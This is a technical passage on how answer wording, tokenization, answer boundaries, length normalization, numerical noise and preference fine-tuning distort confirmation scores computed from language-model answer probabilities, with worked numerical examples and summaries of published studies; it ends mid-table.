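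A confirmation measure needs the probability of the whole answer class, which contains every wording that counts as the same answer to the question. The probability of a single string understates it. (One string can also correspond to several token sequences, which divides its probability further.)

### The share of the scored wording

The scored probability is a product:

P(scored wording) = P(answer class) × share of the scored wording

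If the model gives an answer a total probability of 0.30, divided evenly between the wordings "computer" and "PC", then "computer" gets 0.15. The effect on a confirmation score depends on whether the reasoning changes how that probability is divided between the wordings.

| Class probability | Share | Scored probability | Difference | Log ratio | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.90 | 1 in both | 0.30 to 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 3.04 |
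| 0.30 to 0.90 | ½ in both | 0.15 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| 0.30 in both | ½ to 1 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 0.30 to 0.90 | ½ to 1 | 0.15 to 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.79 | 3.93 |

If a wording's share of its answer's probability is constant, the log ratio is correct because the share cancels. The weight of evidence drops by half because the calculation counts "PC" as a rival answer. A constant format preference instead cancels in the weight of evidence and distorts the log ratio. Both kinds of constant cancel in the pairwise log odds. If the only rival answer is "typewriter", which has just one wording, the odds of "computer" against it rise from 0.15/0.70 to 0.45/0.10, a factor of 21, which gives the original 3.04 nats.

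In the third row, the reasoning leaves the class probability unchanged, yet the answer seems to gain ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In general,

measured log ratio = log ratio of the class + ln (share with reasoning / share without)

The share is likely to change, because a model that repeats the answer stated in its reasoning usually repeats the wording too. The error can also go the other way. Suppose the reasoning ends with "so the answer is a PC", the class probability rises from 0.30 to 0.90, and the share of "computer" falls from 0.50 to 0.10. The scored probability then falls from 0.15 to 0.09, a log ratio of −0.51, so reasoning that strongly supports the answer seems to count against it.

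### Dividing by the wording's usual probability

Holtzman and colleagues wanted to improve accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where a rare wording can make the right option lose. They divide each option's probability by its probability after a short "domain premise", a prompt that indicates the type of answer but omits the question. For one dataset this is the string "? the answer is:". The logarithm of the result is the domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI):

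PMI = ln [P(answer | question) / P(answer | domain premise)]

They tested the corrected score on 16 sets of questions with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. Depending on the model, it was best or tied for best on 63% to 87% of the sets. With the largest GPT-3, the correction raised accuracy on one set of science questions (OpenBookQA) from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on another (ARC Easy) from 73.5% to 63.3%. ARC Easy contains many stock answers, so an answer's high probability without the question may be a useful clue there.

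Reversing a set of cause-and-effect questions tested whether competition between wordings caused the low scores. In the original order, the model had to complete "The bar closed because" with "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". In the reversed order, each option came first and the model always had to complete it with "the bar closed", so the scored string was the same for every option. In the original order, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. In the reversed order, "the bar closed" had a log-probability of about −12 after either one.

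Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition between wordings was the main reason uncorrected probabilities did badly. Their accuracy figures support this less clearly than the example does. Uncorrected scoring did better on the reversed questions for four of the eight models, equally well for one and worse for three, including the largest. The reversed sentences are also less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

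Under the share model, the correction removes the effect of wording only if the wording has the same share of its class's probability after the question as after the domain premise. Even then, it gives a ratio of class probabilities, not the class probability. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) points out that the correction also lowers an answer's score on each question if the model gives that answer high probability on many questions.

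The formula is itself a log-ratio confirmation measure, with the question as the evidence and the answer as the hypothesis. If a researcher measures the effect of the reasoning by subtracting the corrected score before it from the corrected score after it, the domain term cancels. Suppose "San José" has a probability of 0.01 after "The answer is:", 0.30 after the question and 0.90 after the question and the reasoning. The corrected scores are ln 30 = 3.40 and ln 90 = 4.50 nats, and they differ by 1.10, the same as without the correction. That difference still includes any change during the reasoning in this wording's share of the answer's probability.

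Correcting only the score after the reasoning gives 4.50 nats, but 3.40 of those are support from the question. The other measures cannot use the corrected values, because 30 and 90 are not probabilities. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that a PMI-corrected answer score can exceed 1. Rescaling the corrected values to sum to one over the listed options only adds a constant to each pairwise log odds, and this constant cancels, as a stable format preference does.

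### A bound on changes to the prediction

Wiegreffe and colleagues asked how much competition there can be in the first place. They define it as the class probability minus the probability of the listed wording, summed over all the options. The classes together cannot have a probability above one, so

competition ≤ 1 − total probability of the listed wordings

Competition between wordings cannot change which option ranks first if the probability left over after the top two options is smaller than the gap between them. For example, if the top option has a probability of 0.55 and the second has 0.35, the remaining 0.10 is smaller than the gap of 0.20. Even if all of the remainder belonged to other wordings of the second option, that option would reach only 0.45.

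One remedy is to list the options in the prompt so that the model uses their wording. In tests of six models, listing lettered options raised the options' total probability to nearly 100%. When the prompt included the options and two worked examples, competition between wordings could have changed the predictions of instruction-tuned models on at most 5% of the questions.

Accuracy did not always rise with the total. On exam questions, the correlation between them across prompts was 1.00 for FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model, but −0.84 for the base model OPT 30B. Listing the options shows a model which strings to use but not which one is right. The total averaged 0% when the models saw neither the question nor the options, and 67% when they saw only the options. Adding the question to the options raised the total by only 3 points but accuracy by 12. Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that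 the PMI correction helped when the prompt did not list the options, but generally lowered accuracy for the strongest models when it did.

The bound guarantees the ranking of the options, but their probabilities can change a lot without changing that ranking. Suppose the top option goes from 0.55 to 0.90 with reasoning and the second from 0.35 to 0.05. The leftover probability, 0.10 before the reasoning and 0.05 after it, is too small to change the ranking, but some or all of it may belong to the top option. The top option's class probability is therefore between 0.55 and 0.65 before the reasoning and between 0.90 and 0.95 after it. The log ratio could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.55 nats, and the weight of evidence from 1.58 to 2.74 nats.

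Leaving out other wordings can cause a larger error on the log scale when the answer is improbable. If the scored wording has a probability of 0.001 and the leftover probability is 0.01, the class probability could be 0.011, which is 2.40 nats higher. The correct answer to a hard question often has a low probability before the model reasons, so the error tends to affect the prior most.

### Evidence from newer models

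The PMI correction is still in use. For example, *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies it to three sets of multiple-choice questions. But results depend on the scoring rule. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), three scoring rules selected the same option only about 60% of the time.

In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that the PMI correction does not remove the effect of wording. They trained one set of models on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so that both had access to the same facts. On easy science questions, the one-billion-parameter English model was 5.3 points more accurate than the Spanish one. The PMI correction reduced the gap to 4.4 points, and dividing by the number of tokens widened it to 8.0. When the models wrote their own answers, the gap almost disappeared (33.1%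 and 33.2%).

Part of the gap came from English words in the Spanish model's prompt. With five worked examples and prompts in each model's own language, the gap was 2.3 points. The researchers then wrote several paraphrases of each option and scored each option by its most probable wording, which reduced the gap to 0.3 points. Two English models, one trained on the original text and one on text translated into Spanish and back, showed a similar pattern.

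They also tested four models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. Replacing only the correct answer with its most probable paraphrase raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points. This gain overstates the problem, because giving only the correct answer a choice of wordings can hardly lower its score, but it does show that wording still matters in large models. In one of the small models, changing "parasite-host" to "parasitism" raised the log-probability from −4.2 to −0.5, an increase larger than most of the confirmation scores in the San José example.

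Training methods that reward a model for the probability it assigns to a reference answer after reasoning face the same difficulty. *RLPR* (2025) gives an example of two answers with token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The answers differ only in the first token, as synonyms might, but the second is five times as probable. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that these rewards still undervalue correct paraphrases. Adding equivalent answers helped one method only slightly, perhaps because the reasoning had already fixed the wording, leaving little probability for the alternatives.

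### Adding up an answer class

The direct remedy is to add the probabilities of all the wordings that express the same answer. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a medical example. One prompt yields a probability of 0.45 for "urgent review" and 0.15 for "immediate escalation", while an equivalent prompt yields 0.20 and 0.40. The sum is 0.60 both times. Someone who scored only "urgent review" would find that its log probability fell by 0.81 nats with no change in meaning.

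Janeiro and colleagues use the probability of the most likely wording instead of the sum, because they want to know whether the model has the knowledge in any form. In a confirmation score, using this maximum brings back the spurious gain. If "computer" and "PC" each have a probability of 0.15 and the reasoning shifts all of the probability of "PC" to "computer", the maximum rises from 0.15 to 0.30, while the sum stays at 0.30. Averaging the log-probabilities is worse, since a single rare paraphrase can pull the average down. In their comparison of the English and Spanish models with eight billion parameters, the gap was 4.1 points with averaging, 1.1 with the sum and 0.5 with the maximum.

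The listed wordings must not overlap. The probability that an answer begins with "United States" already includes the cases where it continues with "of America", so adding the probability of "United States of America" would count those cases twice. Including the end of the answer in every string avoids this.

No list of classes is complete, so some probability is left over. Dixon keeps it in a separate category and proves a bound on the error from ignoring it and rescaling the listed classes to sum to one. If the total error in the listed classes is e, their combined probability is at least m, and e is less than m, then the rescaled probabilities are off by at most 2e/m in total. With e = 0.03, the bound is 0.075 when m is 0.80 but 0.30 when m is 0.20. Direct answers often leave more probability uncovered than answers after reasoning, so the prior is again the less reliable of the two.

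The alternative is to sample many answers, group them by meaning and count how many fall into each group. This needs no list in advance. Baldonado, Bonomo-Braberman and Braberman (2025), in *Towards a Probabilistic Framework for Analyzing and Improving LLM-Enabled Software*, used this method on a task where equivalence can be tested exactly. A model translated descriptions of 62 small programs into formal specifications, 30 times each, and a solver checked which specifications were logically equivalent. Baldonado et al. treated each invalid output as a separate class. Merging these outputs could have made "invalid" the most common class for some programs, but would not have changed the frequency of the correct class.

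They also sampled with settings that favour the more probable tokens, so their frequencies describe the software as users would run it rather than the model's unadjusted probabilities. As with estimates of the marginal answer probability, a small sample can miss a rare answer, which leaves the log ratio undefined.

No solver can check whether two answers in ordinary language are equivalent, so another model usually judges which answers match. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) asks several variants of a model whether two answers to a question are the same. The match score is the probability of "yes", summed over its different spellings, relative to "no". An answer joins a class if its match score with the most probable member is at least one half. The paper forms a finer grouping from the variants' lower probabilities and a coarser one from their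 higher ones. A researcher could calculate a confirmation score under both groupings and report the range.

Grouping answers by comparing each one with a single member of a group assumes that two answers that match a third also match each other. This assumption fails for approximate answers. "About 2 million" may match both "1.9 million" and "2.1 million", although those two do not match each other. Even when the grouping is correct, the summed probability may not be calibrated.

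### Answers that belong to no clear class

Assigning some strings to a class changes the hypothesis. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, ask where "probably heads" belongs when a model predicts a coin toss. Suppose the model gives "heads" a probability of 0.60, "probably heads" 0.10 and "tails" 0.30 before the reasoning, and 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20 afterwards. If the class contains only "heads", its probability falls from 0.60 to 0.20, a log ratio of −1.10. If it also contains "probably heads", its probability rises from 0.70 to 0.80, a log ratio of +0.13. The reasoning has made the model's wording more cautious and heads slightly more likely as its prediction, and a single class cannot represent both changes.

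Partial answers cause a similar problem. A model asked who wrote the *Communist Manifesto* might give "Marx" 0.50 and "Marx and Engels" 0.40 before reasoning, and 0.05 and 0.90 after. The log ratio is 0.81 nats if only the full answer counts, and 0.05 if "Marx" counts as well. Both figures are legitimate, but the first measures support for the complete answer, and the second measures support for the claim that Marx was an author.

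A precise answer can imply a less precise one. "7.2%" implies "between 5% and 10%", so the two are compatible but not equivalent. A class for the range should include the exact figure, but a class for the exact figure should exclude the range. In Holtzman and colleagues' examples, "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" are both good explanations for a closed bar, but they give different times. Adding their probabilities gives the probability of some explanation based on the late hour, which is a broader hypothesis than either.

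A graded score avoids the yes-or-no decision. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) scores a model's answer by the probability that the model would produce the reference answer after giving its own. This can give a near miss partial credit in training. But the score is the probability of one exact string, so it may be low for a good synonym, and the average score is not the probability of any definite claim.

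The researcher therefore has to state the hypothesis and fix the classes before looking at the scores, and use the same classes with and without the reasoning. If two groupings are reasonable, it makes sense to report both results. If the results have opposite signs, as with "probably heads", the researcher has to choose between the two hypotheses before using the score to judge whether the reasoning supports the answer.

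### Why lettered options do not settle the matter

Making the model choose between A, B, C and D removes nearly all variation in wording. The researcher no longer has to decide which strings mean the same, but the model has to match its answer to an option and the option to a letter. A bias toward certain letters can affect the result, and the model may be unable to use the format at all. Qian and colleagues compared ways of testing models during training and found that scoring the full text of the answers worked better than lettered options for models with two billion parameters, and that lettered options became competitive only in larger models.

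The list also changes the hypothesis from "the answer is San José" to "San José is the best option listed". Suppose a model answering freely gives San José a probability of 0.30, Alajuela 0.10 and Cartago, the former capital, 0.60. After reasoning, it gives them 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Assume that listing only some of the cities doesn't change their relative probabilities.

| Cities on the list | San José before | San José after | Log ratio | Weight of evidence |
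|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 3.04 |
| San José and Alajuela | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 1.79 |
| San José and Cartago | 0.33 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 3.58 |

The same reasoning seems to give weak or strong support depending on which wrong answers the question includes. *PromptNCE* (2026) proves a related result for an ideal chooser that picks the true answer from a list of random alternatives. The logarithm of its probability of picking an answer equals the answer's PMI minus a term that is the same for every answer on the list. This term cancels when one compares two answers in the same context. But it depends on the list and the context, so it need not cancel when one compares the same answer with and without reasoning.

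The pairwise log odds do not have this problem. Under the same assumption, the odds of San José against Alajuela rise from 3 to 18, so the log odds rise by 1.79 nats, whether or not Cartago is on the list.

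## How tokenization and answer length affect the number

Even when the wording of an answer is fixed, its probability depends on how software splits it into tokens, where the answer begins and ends, and whether the score includes an adjustment for length. The split usually matters very little, but the other two choices can change a confirmation score a great deal.

### One string, many token sequences

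Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and merges neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of rules. It therefore always cuts a given string the same way, and the result is called the canonical tokenization. The model's vocabulary usually allows other cuts. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, give the example of "Tokens", which the Llama 2 tokenizer cuts into "Tok" and "ens", although "Tok", "en" and "s" spell the same word.

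The true probability of a string, called its marginal probability, is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenizations. Suppose a model gives "Tok" a probability of 0.50. After "Tok", it gives "ens" 0.90 and "en" 0.004, and after "Tok" and "en", it gives "s" 0.50. The canonical tokenization, "Tok" + "ens", has a probability of 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45, and "Tok" + "en" + "s" has a probability of 0.50 × 0.004 × 0.50 = 0.001. If these were the only two tokenizations, "Tokens" would have a probability of 0.451. The standard practice is to score only the canonical tokenization, which here understates the log-probability by 0.002 nats.

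The other tokenizations get so little probability because the model saw only canonical ones in training. But "Tokens" alone has 51 of them, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the string. Geh and colleagues prove that computing the exact sum over all tokenizations is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. They therefore estimated the sum by sampling, and in most cases it was practically equal to the canonical probability.

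They also found exceptions. For "tongueless", the model Gemma puts 47.4% of the word's probability on the canonical "tong", "uel", "ess" and 51.8% on the more natural "tongue", "less". For the string "Hypnopaturist", the canonical share is only 0.04%. Scoring only the canonical tokenization would understate the log-probability by 0.75 nats for "tongueless" and 7.8 nats for "Hypnopaturist". As with competing wordings, this error cancels in a log ratio if the canonical share is the same with and without the reasoning. The share may differ, because a model that copies a word from its reasoning may also copy the tokenization used there.

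In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) measured the average error from leaving out other tokenizations of ordinary text, using two small models, GPT-2 and BLOOM. Including them usually improved the log-likelihood by less than 0.5%, but by 1% to 2% for some material, such as Twitter posts, transcribed speech and Basque text. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia, the gap was 0.005 bits per character, or about 0.03 nats for a ten-character answer. This average overstates the gap for most answers, because rare words such as "temnospondyls" cause much of it. For 90% of the words, the sampling procedure gave the canonical tokenization a probability above 0.999.

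There is also a theoretical objection to scoring only canonical tokenizations. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, point out that the resulting probabilities can sum to less than one over all strings, since the model reserves some probability for sequences that no tokenizer would produce. Their remedy is to condition on the output being canonical:

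P(string | canonical) = P(canonical tokenization of the string) / Z

Z is the probability that the model's output is canonical throughout. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the correction improved the log-likelihood by 1.4 bits per text, which implies a Z of about 0.38. That figure is for complete texts, where a single unusual cut makes the whole text non-canonical. Z is normally much closer to one for a short answer.

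Dividing by Z does not change the relative probabilities of two answers in the same context, so the pairwise log odds stay the same. The log ratio changes only if Z differs between the two contexts. If Z rose from 0.99 without the reasoning to 0.999 with it, the log ratio would change by 0.009 nats.

A researcher who suspects an exception can check for it with little compute. In *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) list tokenizations without using the model, then score them with it. They start with every sequence that splits one canonical token in two and add a random sample of other short sequences. Because no sequence appears twice, the sum of the probabilities can't exceed the true value. The method was up to 36 times as fast as the usual sampling and gave a higher, and therefore closer, estimate in 52% to 83% of cases. In nearly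 all their question-answering tests, choosing answers by canonical probability was more accurate than choosing them by the combined probability of the other tokenizations.

The canonical probability is good enough for short answers made of common words. The check is worth making for gene names, unusual surnames and other long, rare words. A model's reasoning is also better saved as tokens than as text. Geh and colleagues found that longer generated texts are less likely to have the canonical tokenization, so converting saved text back into tokens can produce a context slightly different from the one the model wrote.

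### The space before the answer

An unusual tokenization does more damage when the researcher builds it into the prompt. Multiple-choice prompts often end with "Answer:", and the researcher then reads the probabilities of the option letters. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "D" with and without a leading space. If the prompt ends at the colon, the expected next token is the letter with its leading space, as in the canonical tokenization. If the prompt already includes the space, the model has to continue with the bare letter, which rarely or never appeared in that position in training.

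*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions in 15 models. Keeping the space with the letter raised every model's accuracy on a broad set of exam questions, usually by less than three points. The largest gain on any dataset was more than 11 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on questions about how a situation continues. On the exam questions, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct ranked first when the space was in the prompt, but Qwen 2.5 72B ranked first when it was part of the answer.

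Calibration also improved in most models. The expected calibration error of Gemma 3 4B fell from 0.074 to 0.017. These figures use probabilities rescaled to sum to one over the option letters, so they do not reflect any change in the letters' total probability. A confirmation score that uses a letter's raw probability could change more.

The wrong convention may distort the prior and the posterior by different amounts, so using the same convention with and without the reasoning does not guarantee that the error cancels. For Llama 3.1 8B, moving the space raised accuracy from 61.5% to 63.9% when the model answered directly. After a chain of thought, the gain was half a percentage point and not statistically significant, though the calibration error fell from 0.064 to 0.038. The simplest safeguard is to tokenize the prompt and answer together and check that no token spans the boundary between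 them.

### Where the answer ends

As with "United States" and "United States of America", the probability that a reply begins with "1" includes the replies "12" and "100". Vieira and colleagues distinguish this prefix probability from the probability of the complete string:

P(answer is exactly "1") = P(answer begins with "1") × P(answer ends after "1")

Leaving out the second factor can reverse a result. Suppose a model writes numbers one digit at a time. Without reasoning, it starts its answer with "1" with probability 0.40, then stops half the time and adds a "2" the other half. After reasoning that supports 12, it starts with "1" with probability 0.95 but stops there only 2% of the time.

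| Scored event | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer begins with "1" | 0.40 | 0.95 | +0.86 |
| Answer is exactly "1" | 0.20 | 0.019 | −2.35 |
| Answer is exactly "12" | 0.20 | 0.931 | +1.54 |

The reasoning strongly counts against 1, but a researcher who does not score the end of the answer would conclude that it supports 1.

An answer can end with a full stop, a line break or the special token that closes the model's reply. Scoring only one of these understates the answer's probability, and the reasoning may change which one the model uses. The researcher should add up the probabilities of all the tokens that can end the answer, or fix the format so that only one can, for example by requiring a closing bracket.

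### When the first token stands for the answer

Many studies use only the probability of the answer's first token because it takes a single computation. For a longer answer, this is again a prefix probability. In the first example about Costa Rica, the model gave "San" a probability of 0.40 and "San José" 0.30, perhaps because some of the probability of "San" came from San Salvador. If the reasoning raises these probabilities to 0.92 and 0.90, the log ratio is 0.83 nats for the first token and 1.10 nats for the whole name.

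With lettered options, one token is the whole answer, but the model may not start its reply with a letter. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, checked whether the option letter with the highest first-token probability matched the answer the model then wrote. They tested six instruction-tuned models on exam questions and survey questions about public issues, and used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in each written reply.

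The first-token answer differed from the written answer on 51.4% of exam questions for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, 13.2% for the 70-billion-parameter version, and 9% to 15% for three Mistral models. On the survey questions, the mismatch rate reached 66.2% for the smallest Llama model. Some replies opened with a phrase such as "Sure", and in others the model refused to answer. The smallest Llama model got 34.9% of the exam questions right when judged by its first tokens and 41.0% when judged by its written answers.

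An example in the prompt could also shift the first token more than the written answer. When the prompt showed a sample question with the reply "Answer: C", the largest Llama model gave "C" the highest first-token probability about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. A follow-up study, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that when the two disagreed, written answers were more robust to changes in the prompt than first-token probabilities.

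These models are several generations old, and newer ones may follow a required format more reliably. The problem remains for any model that doesn't normally open with the answer, because the letter's probability then describes a kind of reply the model rarely gives. This affects the direct-answer probability most, since a model that has finished reasoning is usually about to state its answer. Starting the reply with a fixed phrase such as "The answer is (" reduces the problem. Researchers should also sample some complete replies to check that the most probable letter matches what the model writes.

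### Dividing by length

Every additional token multiplies the answer's probability by a number no greater than one. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a one-token answer has a probability of 0.5 and a four-token answer about 0.06. As *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) notes, choosing the option with the highest total log-probability therefore often means choosing the shortest one. A common remedy is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens T:

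normalized score = exp[(1/T) × ln P(answer)] = P(answer)^(1/T)

*LUMOS* (2026), which traces what models know back to their training data, scores each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, given the question and the model's own reasoning.

The result is no longer the probability of the answer. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, one four tokens long and the other a single token, and the reasoning raises the probability of the longer answer from 0.30 to 0.90.

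| Answer and score | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tokens, probability | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Four tokens, normalized | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| One token, probability | 0.70 | 0.10 | −1.95 |
| One token, normalized | 0.70 | 0.10 | −1.95 |

Without reasoning, the normalized scores sum to 1.44 and rank the longer answer first, although the model would give the shorter one in 70 of 100 replies. The log odds between the two answers rise by 3.04 nats when calculated from the probabilities, but by only 2.22 nats from the normalized scores.

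A log ratio needs no correction for length, because it compares the probability of the same answer with and without the reasoning. The answer has four tokens in both cases, and the log ratio is the sum of the changes in their log-probabilities. Normalizing divides this sum by four, so the same rise from 0.30 to 0.90 would count as 1.10 nats for a one-token answer and 0.27 for this one. Dividing by length distorts comparisons between questions, though it doesn't change how different pieces of reasoning rank for one fixed answer. Li and colleagues, for example, average over tokens when they count steps with a gain above 0.5, so a four-token answer needs a total gain of more than 2 nats to pass the threshold, while a one-token answer needs more than 0.5.

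Length can still matter indirectly. A long answer usually has a low probability before the reasoning, which leaves more room for the log ratio to grow. If a full-sentence answer starts at one in a million, its log ratio can reach 13.8 nats, and much of that gain may come from the reasoning fixing the wording. Dividing by the number of tokens would not separate this effect from support for the answer, which is a reason to score short answers or whole answer classes instead.

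Even for ranking options, normalization can overcorrect. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compared singular verbs that take two tokens with plural forms that take one. After the early stages of training, the two-token form always had the higher average log-probability, probably because the first part of a word makes the rest easy to predict. Dividing by the number of characters can also favor longer answers. If "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 0.5, their normalized scores are 0.79 and 0.71, so "yes" scores higher only because it has one more letter. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating models, raises this objection, though it finds little practical difference between the two methods when the options are long or similar in length.

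Qian and colleagues note that only the unnormalized scores are the model's true probabilities. The difference measure and the weight of evidence should therefore always use the total probability of the answer.

### Numerical noise

The same model can give different log-probabilities for the same input. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can affect the result. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate this with BF16, a 16-bit number format that many systems use to run language models. In BF16, adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0078, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. Graphics processors (GPUs) run many additions in parallel, in an order that can depend on the hardware and on how many prompts the system processes in a batch.

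Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two types of GPU, with two or four GPUs and three batch sizes. They measured how much the probability of the most likely token varied between these set-ups. The average standard deviation was roughly 0.002 to 0.006 in the 16-bit format BF16 and roughly 0.0003 to 0.0009 in FP16, which also has 16 bits but rounds less coarsely. In the 32-bit format FP32, it was close to zero.

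The size of the noise depends on the probability. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt 50 times in BF16 alongside other, randomly chosen questions, and recorded the ten most probable tokens at every position. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, mostly because they were close to zero, and about 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The variation was largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, but the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, varied by similar amounts at all levels.

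For confirmation measures, a very low answer probability is therefore less stable than it looks. If noise raises the log odds of an answer by 0.02 nats, a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.505, while a probability of 0.001 becomes 0.00102. The second change is negligible on the difference measure, but it adds 0.02 nats to both the log-probability and the log odds, and weight of evidence is measured in log odds. Near a probability of one half, a standard deviation of 0.002 to 0.006 corresponds to about 0.01 to 0.02 nats in the log odds, and a spread of 5 percentage points, as in Fu and colleagues' more extreme cases, to 0.20 nats.

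Fu and colleagues, who used a single GPU and changed the accompanying prompts, found more variation with larger batches. Yuan and colleagues, who compared different hardware set-ups at each batch size, found more with smaller ones. Until someone resolves this disagreement, it is safer to keep the batch and the hardware the same for the prior and the posterior than to rely on a particular batch size.

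Running all calculations in FP32 nearly eliminates the noise but doubles the memory and time required. Yuan and colleagues reduce memory use by 34% by storing the model's weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits for each calculation. The researcher should also generate the reasoning once and reuse it, because a tiny difference in probability can change one word early in a chain of thought and lead to a different argument. A second measurement would then score different evidence.

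Log-probabilities from commercial services can also vary because the provider may change the model or the system that runs it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months. Log-probabilities fluctuated even when nothing seemed to have changed, and the researchers detected 37 probable changes that the providers had not announced. A prior measured in one month and a posterior measured in the next may therefore come from different models. The services also return only the 5 to 20 most probable tokens, so an improbable answer may be missing from the list. The list then gives only an upper limit on that answer's prior, and therefore only a lower limit on the log ratio.

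Noise of a few hundredths of a nat hardly matters for a log ratio of 1.10, but it matters when a researcher scores reasoning step by step and most gains are close to zero. Repeating the measurement on identical input shows how large the noise is, and a researcher should not interpret any gain smaller than that.

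## What preference fine-tuning does to answer probabilities

An answer probability depends on how the model was trained, even when the prompt, the answer class and the tokens are fixed. Most models in everyday use have gone through preference fine-tuning, which raises the probability of replies that people prefer or a reward model scores highly. This training can make the probabilities less accurate, and it also changes what they estimate.

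### Three numbers for one coin

Wagner and Abend explain the change with a biased coin. Suppose the probability of heads is 0.60, but people writing about coin tosses mention heads 75% of the time. A model optimized for accuracy should give "heads" a probability of 1, rather than 0.60 or 0.75, because always predicting heads is right 60% of the time, while predicting heads at random in 60% of cases is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

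Pretraining aims at the frequency of the word. Its loss is the average negative log-probability of the next token in real text. If "heads" comes next with frequency f and the model gives it probability q, the average loss is

−f ln q − (1 − f) ln (1 − q)

which is lowest when q = f. This frequency equals the probability of the event only if the text reports events faithfully. Wagner and Abend mention the finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom bother to say that a banana is yellow.

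Reward training pushes a model toward the response with the highest average reward. Suppose one of two outcomes has a 60% chance of occurring, and the model predicts that outcome with probability q. If a correct prediction earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest when q = 1.

A model that reached this goal would be useless for measuring confirmation, because its answer probabilities would show only whether the evidence changes which answer is best. Evidence that raises the probability of heads from 0.55 to 0.95 has a weight of 2.74 nats, but the model would always answer "heads" both before and after it, so the difference and the log ratio would be zero. Evidence that raises the probability from 0.45 to 0.55 has a weight of only 0.40 nats, but it would change the model's response from never "heads" to always "heads".

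Wagner and Abend conclude that when researchers find overconfidence in tuned models, as they often do, the finding is largely a "category error", because response probabilities were never meant to match the chance that a response is correct. They recommend asking the model to state a probability instead. But their argument concerns ideal cases, and real tuned models may lie anywhere between the two targets.

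Even without reward training, a base model's probabilities can shift towards the best answer when the prompt is a question. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good text predictor should give "are" a probability that roughly matches how often it follows that phrase in text. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to follow, the best answer is always "are", so the model may give it a higher probability than its frequency in text.

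### Rewards with a penalty

In practice, reward training usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage. Write π₀(y) for the reference model's probability of a reply y, π(y) for the tuned model's probability and r(y) for the reward. Training maximizes

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned distribution has moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum in a few lines. A Lagrange multiplier λ keeps the probabilities summing to one, and the derivative with respect to each π(y) must be zero:

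r(y) − β (ln [π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp[r(y)/β] / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to control theory and notes that it is the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics. It also has the form of Bayes' theorem, with exp[r(y)/β] in place of the likelihood. The tuned model behaves as if it had received evidence in favour of highly rewarded replies.

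For two replies a and b, Z cancels:

ln [π(a) / π(b)] = ln [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)] / β

Preference fine-tuning thus shifts the log odds between two answers by the difference in their rewards divided by β. Like a format preference, this shift cancels in a confirmation score only if it is the same with and without the reasoning. The table assumes β = 0.1 and only one alternative to "San José".

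| Reward gap in favour of "San José" | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Weight of evidence |
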